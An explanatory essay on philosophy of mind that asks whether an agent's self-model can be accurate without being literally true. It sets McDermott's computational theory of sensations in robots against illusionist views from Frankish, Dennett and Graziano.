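# Can an agent's self-model be accurate without being literally true?

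## What a self-model is and what it says about its owner

A self-model is an internal representation that a system uses to answer questions about itself, including what it will do. People have one, and so do some simple computer programs. The human self-model represents its owner as someone who chooses freely, is a single self, and has sensations that feel a certain way. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued for decades about whether any of that is true. Some of them argue that the self-model can be accurate even if nothing in the brain or the machine literally matches it. Judging this position requires some definitions, because "accurate" and "true" mean much the same thing in ordinary speech.

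### Models and questions

In *Matter, Mind and Models* (1965), the computer scientist Marvin Minsky defined an object A\* as a model of an object A, for an observer B, to the extent that B can use A\* to answer the questions about A that interest B. B encodes a question as input to A\*, runs A\*, and decodes the output into an answer. The model is good, for B, if these answers mostly agree with those B would get from A itself.

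A metro map that draws every line straight is a good model for working out where to change trains but a poor one for judging how far apart two stations are. A model is therefore good only relative to the questions an observer wants to answer. Minsky insisted that modelling is a relation among the observer, the model A\* and the thing modelled, A. He held that anyone who tries to leave out the observer ends up reasoning in circles or confused about which features of A are "essential". Under his definition, A\* need not resemble A as long as it answers the observer's questions about A.

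Minsky returned to the idea much later in *Self-Models and Self-Consciousness*, a section of his book *The Emotion Machine*, where he added that a model that works well for some questions may lead to wrong answers to most others. Thinking well therefore depends partly on having good models and partly on choosing the right one for the question. The same is true of self-models. A person may have several for different purposes, and these may lead to conflicting answers.

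A self-model is a model of the system that uses it. The computer scientist Drew McDermott defines the term in *A Computational Theory of Consciousness*, a chapter of his 2001 book *Mind and Mechanism*. If a system M uses a computational model to predict the behaviour of a system S, the model is a self-model when S = M. McDermott wrote this partly to take the mystery out of the term.

### Why a planner appears in its own model

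An agent that plans has to predict what will happen if it takes each action open to it, and its own body and actions are among the causes. Suppose an agent on a sinking ship is working out how many people a lifeboat must hold, itself included. If it counts only the other people it can see, its answer will be one too low. McDermott gives a similar example of robots that watch their own grippers. An object in the gripper will move with the robot's hand while an object on the table will stay put, so the robot has to predict them differently. To predict where the held object will go, it has to consult its own plans.

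The "plus one" in the lifeboat is an exterior self-model, which treats the agent as a body that has mass and takes up a seat. An interior self-model treats the agent as an information processor that knows certain things, needs time to work others out, and may change its mind. Minsky expected any highly intelligent creature to have a well-developed interior self-model. He argued that advanced problem-solving depends on breaking a problem into parts and allocating effort among them, and that a machine cannot do this without some representation of its own goals and resources. He doubted that such a model could usefully merge with the one the creature uses for simple objects in the outer world.

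Neither kind requires anything exotic. McDermott describes a program that inventories the furniture and equipment in an office, including the computer it runs on. If the program also forecasts future needs, it may predict that this computer will be obsolete in six months and that a smaller, faster one will replace it. The program has then made a prediction about itself, which nobody would find troubling. Its self-model is thin and purely exterior.

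In his other case, a robot must decide how long to plan before it acts. More planning may produce a better plan, but it takes time. Some systems use a statistical model to estimate how much further planning is likely to gain, and they stop when the expected gain no longer justifies the time it would take. Since the same system makes the plan and carries it out, this is a model of its own thinking, and it consists of some statistics about how plans tend to improve.

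Minsky argued that a self-model can include a model of itself without leading to an endless series of models, because the inner model can be much simpler than the whole, and the model inside that one can be empty. He also pointed out that one can construct a Turing machine, the standard mathematical idealisation of a computer, that prints a complete description of itself and can still carry out any other computation. It could even use the description to work out what it would do in an imagined situation. However, a machine cannot analyse each of its steps as it takes them, since it would never get past the first. Everyday self-models are far from complete and, like metro maps, leave out details their users don't need.

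### What the human self-model ascribes to its owner

What a self-model leaves out or lumps together affects how its owner describes himself. In Minsky's account, a man consults his self-model, M\*, when someone asks how tall he is. If someone asks what kind of thing he is, he has to describe M\* itself, and for that he needs a further model, M\*\*, of M\*. If M\* has roughly two parts, one for the body as a physical object and one for goals, meanings and social life, the man will say that he has a mind as well as a body. He will also have trouble explaining how they connect, because the boundary between the two parts is blurred and the links across it are complicated.

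If Minsky is right, the layout of the model is enough to explain why people say that minds and bodies are two different things, whether or not they really are. He concluded that the strength of a person's or machine's conviction on such matters is evidence only about that person's or machine's model of itself. In an example from his later book, Joan's model of herself has a part called Body and a part called Mind, so she can say yes when someone asks whether she has a mind. She can say where it is only if her model includes a link from Mind to Head.

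An attribution is any property that a self-model ascribes to its owner. Being 1.8 metres tall is an unproblematic example, but most of the argument concerns three other attributions.

Part of my self-model is that my choices are open. Before I decide between chocolate and vanilla, I assume that I could have either and that which one I get is up to me. McDermott thinks a planner has to represent its own next action in roughly this way, as "still being solved for".

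Another claim in my self-model is that I am one thing: the same person reads the menu, orders, and later regrets the order. McDermott points out that a brain contains billions of neurons and that its owner could, in principle, model himself as a community of modules, so this is a claim even though it seems obvious. He compares this self-model to that of a self-controlled spacecraft that models itself as a single rigid cylinder. That model may be all the spacecraft needs for steering, although its real shape is more complicated and some of its internal parts have no physical connection to the hull.

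Attributing unity to an agent is easy to confuse with making a claim about its experience. Eric Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, lists unity among ten features that consciousness might require. He means that a subject's experiences at any one moment, such as a sound, a colour and an itch, are joined together. He thinks nobody knows whether consciousness has to be unified in this way. Showing that a system is one agent, in the sense of pursuing a single plan, would not answer that question.

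Finally, my self-model represents my sensations as having felt qualities. For example, ripe tomatoes look one way to me and limes look another. This is the hardest of the three attributions to state without taking sides, and doing so requires two technical terms.

### Phenomenal consciousness and qualia

"Conscious" has several everyday meanings. McDermott lists being awake, paying attention to something, being able to report it, and being aware of oneself, as when a chess player notices his sweaty hands. Phenomenal consciousness means having experiences with felt qualities, which is different from all four. Philosophers often say that there is "something it is like" to be in such a state.

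Schwitzgebel prefers to define phenomenal consciousness by examples. The sting when you pinch the back of your hand has this property, and so does a tune you hum silently. The early visual processing that works out an object's shape from the light on your retina is also mental but lacks the property. Your knowledge that pomegranates are red also lacks it when you aren't thinking about them. On his definition, phenomenal consciousness is whatever obvious thing the first group of cases shares and the second lacks. He concedes that this may look unrigorous, but replies that shared examples can be enough if the target is otherwise clear.

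A quale (plural qualia) is the felt quality of an experience, such as the way red looks or a stubbed toe hurts. Qualia are considered hard to explain because, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, many philosophers argue that even a complete account of the brain would not explain why a given process comes with one feel rather than another, or with any feel at all. This is the core of what the philosopher David Chalmers named the hard problem of consciousness.

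People use the word "qualia" for different things. Michael Tye's *Qualia*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a broad sense and several narrower ones. In the broad sense, qualia are the qualities we notice when we attend to what an experience is like, and Tye thinks it is difficult to deny that they exist. Some philosophers used the word more narrowly, for properties of inner, non-physical pictures that we supposedly look at when we see. Many now use it for features that belong to an experience in itself, apart from anything the experience represents, and that alone determine what it is like. Daniel Dennett used it for properties that are intrinsic to an experience, non-physical, impossible to put into words, and known to their owner without any possibility of error.

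So the claim "there are no qualia" can be modest or startling, depending on the sense of "qualia". Someone who denies qualia in Dennett's sense may still agree that tomatoes look a certain way. The attribution at issue, that my sensations have felt qualities, uses the broad sense because that sense leaves open what the qualities are and whether a physical system could have them.

### Three questions to ask of an attribution

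With these terms in hand, "is the self-model right?" breaks up into questions that can have different answers.

Is the attribution literally true? It is if the owner has the very property that the attribution describes. Nobody's purposes come into this.

A model is accurate for a purpose if someone can use it to answer a given set of questions closely enough to the truth for that purpose. This is Minsky's idea of a good model, and it makes no sense until someone specifies the questions. Minsky (1984) gives the example of a computer icon drawn to look like a door. The icon has no hinges, isn't set in a wall, and works nothing like a door inside, but it stands for a way of getting from one place to another, which is what the user wanted from a door.

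We can ask whether a real property of the system causes an attribution in its self-model. Everything a system reports about itself has some cause inside it, so the test is whether a definite property regularly produces the attribution, such that without the property the attribution would normally be missing. This property need not be the one the attribution describes. In the cases that matter most here, it is a computational property, a fact about how the system stores, transforms and uses information, whatever the system is made of.

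The way computers delete files, which McDermott mentions in passing, is a useful test case. When you delete an old tax return, it disappears from the computer's listing of its contents, so by the computer's own account the file is gone. On an ordinary hard disk, though, the computer has usually just removed the entry that recorded where the pieces of the file were and marked those parts of the disk as free for new files. If "gone" means that the data no longer exists, the account is not literally true. It is accurate for tidying a folder or finding room for new files, but badly inaccurate for selling the computer to a stranger. The account is still caused by a real property of the system, because removing the entry changed the listing and putting it back would make the file reappear there.

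A message can also be literally true without depending on the facts it reports. Suppose a fault makes a computer display "file deleted" after every command. The message will sometimes be literally true, and even useful, but it does not depend on what has happened to any file.

It is fair to object that "deleted" in computing simply means that the entry has gone, which would make the machine's account literally true. We therefore can't judge whether an attribution is literally true until we settle which property it describes, and in the case of free choice or felt qualities, that is a large part of what people disagree about. The cases also differ because a technician can check the listing against the disk, whereas a person who wonders whether his sensations really have felt qualities has mainly his self-model to consult.

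### Four views

McDermott holds that to have free choice or sensations just is to model oneself in a certain way, so a system that models itself that way is right about itself. Others think that attributing free choice or sensations to oneself is a useful misdescription. For sensations, this view is called illusionism. It holds that phenomenal consciousness seems to exist but does not, and that we need to explain why it seems to. Another view is that these attributions are literally true because they describe higher-level facts, which are stated in terms such as "belief" or "choice" that group together many different physical states.

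On the last view, which concerns only sensations, self-modelling does not produce experience at all. The philosopher William Lycan, whom McDermott quotes in order to disagree, says that inner monitoring only makes a subject aware of "a quale that was there".

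## The view that a self-model sets its own standard of accuracy

McDermott disagrees with Lycan because he thinks an ordinary computational system has no place for qualia and no need of them. He argues that a quale arises only when the system models its own perceiving. He defines a sensation as a perceptual event as the self-model represents it. A self-model therefore can't get a sensation wrong in the way a map can get Norway's coastline wrong, because the sensation doesn't exist independently of the model.

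He derives a relaxed standard of accuracy from this. What counts as the right answer to "what is it like to see green?" is flexible, because no other source can contradict the self-model about it. The owner can't check the answer from outside her self-model, and the people she might ask have self-models much like hers. He therefore calls such a self-model accurate, at least "in a sense". He treats free choice similarly, using the example of a robot parked next to a bomb, but sensations are his main case and raise most of the difficulties.

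### The stick that looks bent

Suppose a robot pushes a straight stick into a pool of water, and its vision system registers a bent stick. The robot then feels along the stick and finds it straight. McDermott asks what the robot would need to report this properly. A crude robot types "stick bent" and then "stick straight", as if the stick had changed shape. A better one adds that the stick never bent. If it remembers its earlier reports, it can also say that it first concluded the stick was bent and later concluded it was straight. It still can't report that the stick *looked* bent, because the earlier conclusion is just a brute fact about its past.

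The robot cannot treat the output of its vision system as an output. It has only what McDermott calls normal access, which means it uses the output as information about the world, in this case that there is a bent stick in the pool. With introspective access, it would use the same output as information about the vision system, in this case that the system's current output is "bent". It could then keep the reading without believing it. McDermott thinks brains evolved this ability because it is useful to know when a reading is false. The next time the brain gets a similar reading, it may be able to reach the correct conclusion immediately.

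Archer fish knock insects into the water by shooting droplets at them, so they regularly look through the water's surface, which distorts what people see. McDermott supposes that evolution built a correction for this distortion into their visual systems. If so, archer fish, unlike people, never have a distorted appearance to disbelieve.

McDermott also thinks the starting point of introspective access is largely an accident of design. Someone looking into a stereoscope knows that she is looking at two flat pictures, yet the scene looks deep. Her brain produces the depth by matching small patches of the left eye's image with patches of the right eye's and measuring how far each has shifted. She has introspective access to the depth but not to the matching. A different creature might have access to the shifts and decline to infer any depth from them. Another might have access only to the final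 verdict, "two similar flat pictures", and McDermott suspects a robot like that would be easier to build than one like us.

He uses the word "cognizant" to discuss access without assuming experience. A system is cognizant of something if its self-model can access a representation of it. In practice he finds out what a robot is cognizant of by asking it. He admits that this is a slightly dubious trick, because it treats whatever part of the robot produces the answers as the whole robot.

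Nothing in the account so far requires a felt quality. "Bent" describes a shape. A robot that reports an apparent bend can explain what a real bend would be, but it can't do the same for colour.

### The robot that sees green

McDermott begins by distinguishing the cause of a judgment from a reason for it. An expert who decides that a Rembrandt is a fake can point to features of the painting that persuaded her. When someone judges one note to be higher than another, the cause is that the two notes produce different signals in her ear and some later process compares them. She has no access to that process, so she can't offer it as a reason. People still feel that they have a reason, which is that the notes *sound* different.

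He then imagines a robot whose colour vision works like ours. It has three filters with the same sensitivities as the pigments in a human eye, so it can't distinguish mixtures of light that look identical to people. A comparator uses the filter outputs to measure how similar one colour is to another, including colours the robot has stored. The part of the robot that talks receives only these similarity judgments. It learns "green" as the word for anything that looks similar to tree leaves.

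Suppose the filters give (30, 70, 20) for a leaf, (32, 66, 24) for a painted house and (20, 40, 80) for the sky. If the comparator measures the straight-line distance between these points, the leaf and the house are 6 apart, while the leaf and the sky are about 68 apart. The speech system receives only these distances. It can't work out the filter values from them, because many other sets of values would give the same distances. For instance, swapping the first and third numbers for every colour would leave all the distances unchanged.

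Now someone shows the robot a picture of a green house and asks how it knows the house is green. The robot points at the house. When asked why it treats this as evidence, it doesn't know. If pressed, it will say that the house looks like other green things. It can give no other answer, because similarity judgments are the only link between its colour system and its speech. As far as the robot can tell, green things have something in common that is in plain view and that it can't break down any further. McDermott says this "something" plays the part in the robot that the quale plays in a human mind.

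A colour's look would also seem to the robot to be spread over surfaces. McDermott's example is a painting by the American artist Bob Thompson, who filled human figures with single flat colours. Looking at two yellow figures and two red ones, the robot could say only that one look fills the first pair and a different look fills the second.

A robot with different access to its own workings might be aware of each colour as a string of binary digits. It could then explain that two greens differ in their last digit, but if asked how it tells a 1 from a 0, it would be stuck again. McDermott supposes that a 1 would strike it as indescribably "one-ish". Giving a robot more access lets it explain more, but its explanations will always stop somewhere, because no system has introspective access to everything it does.

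McDermott finds the same stopping point in preferences. He imagines a robot searching a burning building for a baby while its heat sensors go off the scale. The robot may put up with the heat, but the signal keeps drawing its attention, and the robot keeps classifying it as something to get away from. It avoids burning buildings because it dislikes heat, and it has no further reason for disliking heat. He argues that a robot that could question the value of everything would never act. The searching robot's dislike of heat gives it "something like a quale of unpleasantness", though he concedes that unpleasantness is at most one dimension of an experience. Two pains can be equally unpleasant and still feel different.

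### What the robot gets right

The robot's statements about colour differ in status, and sorting them helps show how broadly the word "accurate" can apply.

If the robot reports that the house looks more like a leaf than like the sky, the report is literally true because the comparator found a smaller distance for the leaf. If it hadn't, the robot would have reported something else. The report also supports the prediction that, in poor light, the robot is more likely to mistake the house for foliage than for sky.

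If the robot calls two lights the same colour, its claim may be false as a description of the lights, because two different mixtures of frequencies can produce the same three filter values. The claim is still true as a description of what the robot can tell apart.

Suppose the robot says that green things share a property it can't analyse. That is also true, because their filter values are close together and the robot has no access to those values. An engineer with a wiring diagram could easily analyse the property, so the robot would be wrong to infer from its own inability that the property has no parts.

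The robot would also be wrong, or at least would say nothing new about colours or itself, if it added that green things look alike *because* they share this special greenness. Its comparator finds the things alike first, and its talk of a shared quality follows from that. The added explanation may still be useful, because it stops the robot from working on a question it has no means of answering.

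Being unable to analyse a judgment may not be enough to give it a felt quality. Most English speakers can hear that "a red big ball" is wrong and, like the robot, can't explain their judgment, yet it comes with nothing as vivid as the look of red. McDermott's partial answer is that colour labels fill regions of a picture and judgments about grammar don't. He points out that artists learn to treat what they see as a flat image, in which a distant person is smaller than a near one. A robot able to do this would have to label every surface in the image by its similarity to others. That would bring the robot's account of itself much closer to ours, but it wouldn't settle whether a label becomes a feeling by being laid out in space.

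If one robot has the original filter values and another has the first and third numbers swapped throughout, they agree about every similarity and answer every question in the same way. This raises the older puzzle of whether the leaf looks the same to both. McDermott thinks the question is meaningless, because qualia exist only in self-models and nothing determines what it would mean to compare an item in one self-model with an item in another. The closest possible comparison is within a single self-model. If a technician made the swap overnight in one robot, its values for the next morning's sky would be about 85 away from those it had stored, and it would report that the sky had changed colour. This position is consistent, but it isn't independent support for the theory, because it relies on the claim that qualia exist only in self-models.

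### Descriptions that help to make what they describe

McDermott uses the comparison with computer files, mentioned earlier in connection with deletion, to argue that describing something can help bring it into existence. If you printed out the raw contents of a hard disk, you would get a very long run of characters with a few recognisable phrases in the wrong order. Some of those characters describe how the rest fit together. One block lists the blocks that make up a letter, another lists the files in a folder, and a master block, which the computer reads at startup, points to the outermost folders. Without these descriptions, there would be only scattered pieces of a letter. The entry for a file therefore refers to the file and also helps make it a file.

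Philosophers' usual worry about self-reference hardly arises here. Akman (2002), in *Mind and Mechanism*, a favourable review of McDermott's book, takes its central idea to be that the mind is a self-fulfilling description, much like a window on a computer screen. The window exists because the computer runs procedures on data that describe what the window should be like.

McDermott applies this to the word "I". A robot would do some things whether or not it modelled itself, but it does others only because its self-model ascribes goals, emotions and sensations to a single owner, which leads it to behave like one. McDermott argues that this "I" exists over and above the machine that contains the model, for two reasons. First, the robot can't suspend its belief in the "I", even if it fully understands that the belief comes from its self-model. Second, others will treat the robot as the kind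 of creature it takes itself to be. A child learns the word "choice" while her parents are pressing her to make one, and she later applies it to other people on the assumption that they are in the same state. McDermott expects robots to do this with one another, so that one robot's symbol for a second robot refers to the same self as the second robot's "I".

The comparison works well for goals. You can test whether a disk holds a letter by trying to open the letter, and you can run a similar test on a robot that models itself as wanting to leave a building. If it plans routes to the exit, drops other tasks and tries again when a door won't open, it wants to leave in a fairly ordinary sense of the word. The test for sensations is less clear. Modelling the leaf as green lets the robot sort, match and talk about leaves, but people disagree about whether these abilities add up to a sensation.

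McDermott also uses a second comparison, which fits badly with the one about files. To the objection that nothing in a robot's data is green, he replies that the data only has to support a *belief* in greenness, just as a book about Godzilla doesn't have to be taller than a building. This answers the objection, but a letter exists once the right description is on the disk, while writing books about Godzilla doesn't make Godzilla exist. The robot's belief in greenness is therefore true if greenness is like the letter, but false if it is like Godzilla, however coherent the belief is.

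### Virtual and real consciousness

At first, McDermott attributes only "virtual consciousness" to his robots, meaning that they depend on a self-model in which perceptions have qualia, some states are intrinsically better than others, and decisions are exempt from causal laws. Outsiders could in principle check for this by examining how the system works to see whether it contains such a self-model and relies on it. He then claims that virtual consciousness and real phenomenal consciousness are the same thing.

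McDermott's argument depends on discoveries that he expects but that haven't been made. If cognitive science one day explained the brain entirely as computation and found self-models of the right kind there, everyone would have to agree that people have virtual consciousness. Virtual consciousness would explain every report of a sensation, even the most heartfelt. Anyone who thought that real consciousness was something else would have to say that the brain has both, and that the virtual kind causes people to talk about the real kind. He thinks few people could maintain this position, particularly since the theory also predicts that people will find it impossible to give up their belief in qualia.

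This is a strong argument against an extra ingredient that plays no part in what people say about their experience, but a weaker one for the identity, because the imagined discoveries fit two conclusions. If a self-model explains all the talk about felt qualities, one can conclude with McDermott that the felt qualities were in the self-model all along, or that there never were any.

Scheele sees the difficulty in roughly the same place in another review, *Mind and Mechanism*. He finds it fairly easy to accept that a system needs beliefs about its own experiences to have them, but he thinks whether such beliefs are enough is a separate question. He doesn't know whether the theory will hold up, although he rates it among the best attempts he has read. McDermott also accepts an awkward consequence of the claim that these beliefs are necessary, which is that a perception involves no sensation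 if it never reaches the self-model. On his theory, a thermostat that modelled itself as having sensations would be conscious, but not of any temperature reading that failed to reach its self-model.

Dietrich and Hardcastle (2002), in *A Connecticut Yalie in King Descartes' Court*, object more sharply to McDermott's move from virtual to real. They write that theories of this type begin with states that are "something like" the real thing and then quietly drop the qualifier. They compare McDermott to a motorcyclist who tries to jump the Grand Canyon without enough speed to reach the other side. The charge is partly unfair. McDermott does write "something like a quale" about the robot in the fire, and he points out that he is being careful. When he drops the qualifier, he does so openly, as a separate claim with its own argument. But that argument depends on future science, so for now it is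 incomplete.

Dietrich and Hardcastle also doubt that any theory could do better. They think being conscious gives people the intuition that their experience could be the same whatever the physical world were like, and that no physical explanation will ever satisfy someone with this intuition. McDermott had warned that even a correct materialist theory would sound like explaining consciousness away, and they call this a clever way of making a virtue of implausibility. They are right that sounding wrong doesn't support a theory, but by their own account it isn't much of an objection to McDermott's, since every rival would sound wrong too. Their other criticism is stronger. They would accept a theory they couldn't believe if it made good predictions, as physicists accept quantum mechanics, but they judge that McDermott's doesn't make them.

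O'Brien (2003), in *Virtually Philosophy*, objects to the reliance on future technology. McDermott's claim about what consciousness consists in is substantive whether or not anybody ever builds an intelligent robot, and O'Brien would have preferred that McDermott defend it better instead of making predictions about cognitive science. He finds the philosophy superficial and underdeveloped, whereas Akman says he noticed nothing superficial in it. O'Brien's objection seems right about the identity claim, because the discoveries McDermott hopes for would not settle it. It is less fair to the claim that human brains contain such self-models, which only research on brains could confirm.

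Another objection uses people instead of robots. Schubert, in *Tackling the Pretty Hard Problem*, imagines "sensory mimics", humans who receive only symbolic information, in the form of propositions, through some of their senses. He uses them to argue against crediting a robot with roughly human consciousness just because it deals with people and the world in a human way. One can picture a colour-blind woman with an earpiece that tells her the colour of whatever she looks at. She might pass for someone with normal sight, but nobody would conclude that she sees red. McDermott could agree, because his test concerns the self-model, not outward behaviour, and her self-model represents the colours as spoken words. A mimic whose self-model represented the same messages as colours spread over surfaces would be a harder case. McDermott would have to say that she sees red, and many people would say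 that she is mistaken about her own experience.

### What separates sensations from luck

McDermott's thesis is that nothing can contradict the self-model, but his own example of a computer game shows that this can't be true of everything in it. The player steers a fast-moving worm through a maze. With practice the worm seems to slow down, and the player seems to have plenty of time to decide on each turn. Then something unexpected happens, and the worm seems to speed up and hits a wall. McDermott's explanation is that the worm was never under conscious control. The self-model had registered that things were going well and represented this as the result of decisions by "you". An observer with a stopwatch could contradict the player about the worm's speed, and one who understood the player's brain could contradict him about the decisions. The thesis therefore has to be about narrower questions,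 such as how green looks.

Even there, agreement among self-models is not enough. Everyone could believe that some people are lucky, in the sense that chance favours them, and still be wrong. McDermott accepts this about luck. It is unclear why sensations should be different, when all he can point to is a belief that everyone shares and nobody can give up.

One difference is that a belief in luck can be tested with dice. If you record a supposedly lucky man's next thousand throws, they will come out like anyone else's. No such record could show that tomatoes don't look a certain way to him. But the fact that something's existence can't be disproved is a poor reason to think it exists. Suppose every human self-model included a silent companion who never touched anything and left no traces. No instrument could show that the companions were absent, and nobody would count that as evidence that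 they exist.

The case for sensations is stronger than the case for the companions, because reports of sensations vary with the robot's sensory machinery. Covering one of the robot's filters changes its colour reports in ways that an engineer could predict, but no change to colour vision or any other sense would alter a companion that plays no part in perception. This shows that the robot's talk of green has a definite computational cause, but not that the cause is what the robot describes. Similarly, a run of wins may well be what makes a gambler feel lucky, but it doesn't show that chance favours him.

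McDermott's best reply is to say what a sensation is. He considers a similar objection to his account of free will, that one might as well define divinity as the belief that one is God, which would make anyone deluded enough divine. He answers that he identifies free will with the belief that one's decisions are exempt from causal laws, rather than with the belief that one has free will. He can make the same move here. Having a sensation of green consists in representing a patch as unanalysably similar to certain other things, rather than in believing that one has a sensation. This is a definite condition that a system could fail to meet, and it isn't circular.

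However, you could define luck in the same way. If a lucky person is someone whose self-model represents chance as favouring him, lucky people certainly exist. But their dice still fall like everyone else's, so the definition has changed the subject by leaving out the extra wins. Critics of McDermott think that he has changed the subject too, by leaving out the feeling. He replies that a system with this kind of self-model would be convinced that any such definition left something out, whether or not it did. The believer in luck can't make this reply once someone has counted the throws. McDermott's reply weakens the critics' evidence, since he would expect their conviction either way. For the same reason, their conviction can't help him show that nothing is missing.

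### Accurate, or made up?

It is also somewhat unclear what McDermott himself thinks of the self-model's claims. He explains why a robot would model itself as having sensations, then says that the model would in a sense be accurate. A page later he asks why "stop" at a traffic light looks like this and "go" looks like that, and not the other way round. He answers that his theory can't derive those particular looks, a missing step known as the explanatory gap, and that it explains only why people can't help believing in them. He adds that a self-model's beliefs are mostly useful and close enough to the truth, but that they are impossible to doubt even when the self-model has made them up "out of whole cloth". He lists the belief about the lights among those that nobody can doubt, but doesn't make clear whether he also counts it among the made-up ones.

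O'Brien takes McDermott to mean that experience has no felt quality and that people merely believe it has. Akman, who likes the book far more, also describes the theory as explaining qualia away. McDermott asks readers not to interpret him this way. He says that living things are really alive, even though their chemistry is the same as that of non-living things, and that liquids are really wet, even though atoms are not. Consciousness, he says, is also real but lacks some of the properties people expected it to have.

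The comparison with wetness helps McDermott less than it seems to. Once you know how water molecules cling to one another and to skin, you can see why water wets your hand, but McDermott himself says that nothing comparable follows about the look of a stop light. His theory explains the belief, and a belief can be explained without being true. His later handbook chapter, *Artificial intelligence and consciousness* (2007), likens the computationalist theory to a spoil-sport's explanation of a magic trick. A good explanation of that sort tells you why the audience falsely believed the woman was in two pieces.

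He can escape the contradiction if "accurate" and "made up" apply to different beliefs. The belief that the stop light looks more like a tomato than like a lime is accurate by an outside standard, since anyone can test which things the agent confuses. The belief that its look is a simple quality with no parts would be made up. This reading is sensible, but it is incompatible with the idea that the self-model sets its own standard, because calling the second belief made up means that it fails some test outside the self-model, presumably a comparison with what an engineer would find in the machinery.

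Alternatively, he can insist that a sensation is whatever the self-model represents it as being. Then the belief about how the stop light looks is accurate, but it couldn't have been inaccurate, so calling it accurate tells us very little. In *What Does A Sloman Want?*, a later comment on the computer scientist Aaron Sloman, McDermott (2009) wrote that people are mostly confused about the concept of consciousness and that the word covers many different capacities. If he is right, some of the beliefs people express with the word may be true and others false, and "accurate in a sense" was too simple an answer for all of them.

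## The view that a self-model is a useful misdescription

McDermott compared explaining consciousness to explaining a magic trick, but he still wanted to call the self-model accurate. Illusionists accept the comparison but think he should have called the self-model's description of felt qualities false. Some philosophers and scientists take a similar view of free choice and the self. Most of them think the misdescription is useful, but they disagree considerably about how much of the self-model is false.

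### States that pass for felt qualities

The philosopher Keith Frankish set out the view in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness* (2016). Suppose I look at a ripe tomato. My visual system enters a complicated physical state, and introspection, which Frankish considers another brain process, represents that state as having a simple felt redness. Frankish says that none of my states has this quality. My visual state instead has a physical property that regularly makes introspection represent it this way, which he calls a "quasi-phenomenal" property.

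Frankish rejects only the claim that my states have phenomenal properties. He agrees that I see the tomato, can tell it from a lime and may enjoy looking at it, and that something in me changes in a regular way when I turn from the tomato to the lime.

Frankish compares the problem of phenomenal consciousness to a report that someone has moved an object by thought alone. Investigators can accept the power and revise physics, accept the movement and look for a known force behind it, or conclude that it didn't happen and work out why it seemed to. Frankish recommends the third approach. It replaces the problem of how a brain produces felt qualities with what he calls the illusion problem, which is to explain how a brain comes to represent itself as having them.

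Many people prefer a weaker view, that sensations do have felt qualities and introspection is wrong only about some of their features, for example in representing them as simple or non-physical. Frankish calls this weak illusionism and considers it unstable. He thinks that if you take away everything about felt redness that a physical state couldn't have, you are left with a state that disposes people to say they feel redness, which is all he believes is there. When Frankish says that something seems so, he means only that a brain represents it as being so. This is his answer to critics who object that an illusion needs someone to have it.

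### Why conviction counts for little

The best argument that people could be wrong about something so obvious concerns how anyone manages to *say* that he has experiences. In *Illusionism Big and Small*, the neuroscientist Michael Graziano (2024) imagines that Bob looks at an apple and says there is a red apple in front of him. We can trace his words back through his speech muscles, the brain areas that control them and the areas that handle concepts, to a model of the apple in his visual system, and from there to light from the apple. Neuroscientists would not find this chain controversial.

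Bob then adds that he has a subjective experience of the apple. His brain must also contain the information behind this remark, because otherwise he could not think or say it. If the information came from a felt quality, that quality would have to act on neurons. Graziano calls the step from neurons to feeling Arrow A and the step back Arrow B, and he complains that most theories of consciousness address only Arrow A. Arrow B would require neurons that detect feelings, as cells in the retina detect light, and nobody has found such neurons.

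Graziano argues that having experiences wouldn't by itself explain why Bob says he has them. Bob's brain also has an elaborate pattern of blood flow, which Bob can't report. Having something in your brain doesn't let you know about it unless the brain also represents it in a form you can use.

This is a powerful argument against felt qualities that are separate from physical processes. It is much weaker against someone who thinks a feeling *is* a physical process, since one physical process can affect another. Graziano insists that the neurons would have to respond to the feeling itself and not to the process behind it, but his opponent can deny that the feeling and the process are distinct.

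The argument also falls short of illusionism in another way. Like Minsky's remark about conviction, it shows that Bob's certainty is poor evidence for his belief, but the belief could still be true. To show that it is false, an illusionist must also show that nothing in Bob has the property he describes. Frankish tries to do this by arguing that phenomenal properties, as people conceive of them, have no place in the world that physics describes.

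### The desktop

Daniel Dennett had been defending a similar position for decades. He borrowed the term "user illusion" from software design, where it means the simplified picture of a machine that users see on the screen. A folder on a computer desktop, like Minsky's door icon, looks nothing like the processes inside the machine, but users would get much less done if the screen showed them all of those processes.

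In *Consciousness Explained* (1991) and again in *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), Dennett proposed that people relate to their own brains much as computer users relate to a desktop. On this view, introspection gives me a heavily edited summary of my thinking, and I go wrong when I take it for a description of the machinery. He connected the summary with communication, since people need a short version of what they are doing to explain themselves to others. Dennett stressed one way the comparison fails. A desktop has a person sitting in front of it, but he denied that the brain has any inner screen or viewer.

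If the self-model is like a computer desktop, much of it can still be accurate. If I say that my letter is in the folder marked "Tax", I am right, because the folder corresponds to something in how the computer organises its files. I would be wrong only if I expected to find a small yellow folder inside the case. Many things that people say about their beliefs and plans could be right in this way.

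Dennett was much harsher about qualia. Like McDermott, he saw no reason why a brain should need something red inside it to represent a tomato as red, and he mocked the supposed inner paint as "figment". When people say that a sensation enters consciousness, he asks them what he called the hard question, "And then what happens?" Dennett thought a list of effects, such as remembering the tomato, talking about it and reaching for it, could be a complete answer without including any felt quality. Graziano considers this question close to his own point about Arrow B.

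### From attention to awareness

Frankish and Dennett leave open which brain process people misdescribe when they talk about their experience. Graziano proposes that it is attention. In Graziano and Webb (2015), *The attention schema theory*, attention means a competition among signals. When the brain's representation of the apple wins, it becomes stronger, suppresses its rivals and has more influence on memory, decisions and movement.

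The brain has to control this competition, and engineers have long known that a complicated system is easier to control with a simple model of it. The brain already has such a model of the body, called the body schema, which keeps track of where the limbs are and how far the body extends. When the schema is wrong about where an arm is, the arm misses its target. Graziano and Webb mention women who wore feathered hats and learned to get into cars without hitting the feathers, apparently because the hat had become part of their body schema.

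According to the theory, the brain builds a similar model of its own attention, called the attention schema. The model tracks what attention is on and what effects that has. It leaves out the competing signals and the neurons that inhibit one another, because the brain doesn't need those details to steer attention. The brain combines this model with its models of the apple and of the self, and the result roughly represents me attending to an apple.

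Higher cognition then draws on the combined model, and speech draws on higher cognition. The person therefore describes something that takes hold of the apple, makes it vivid and lets them act on it, but that has no working parts or precise location. People call this awareness. Graziano and Webb argue that attention is the physical reality and awareness is the brain's simplified version of it, as colour is a simplified version of the complex mixture of light that an apple reflects.

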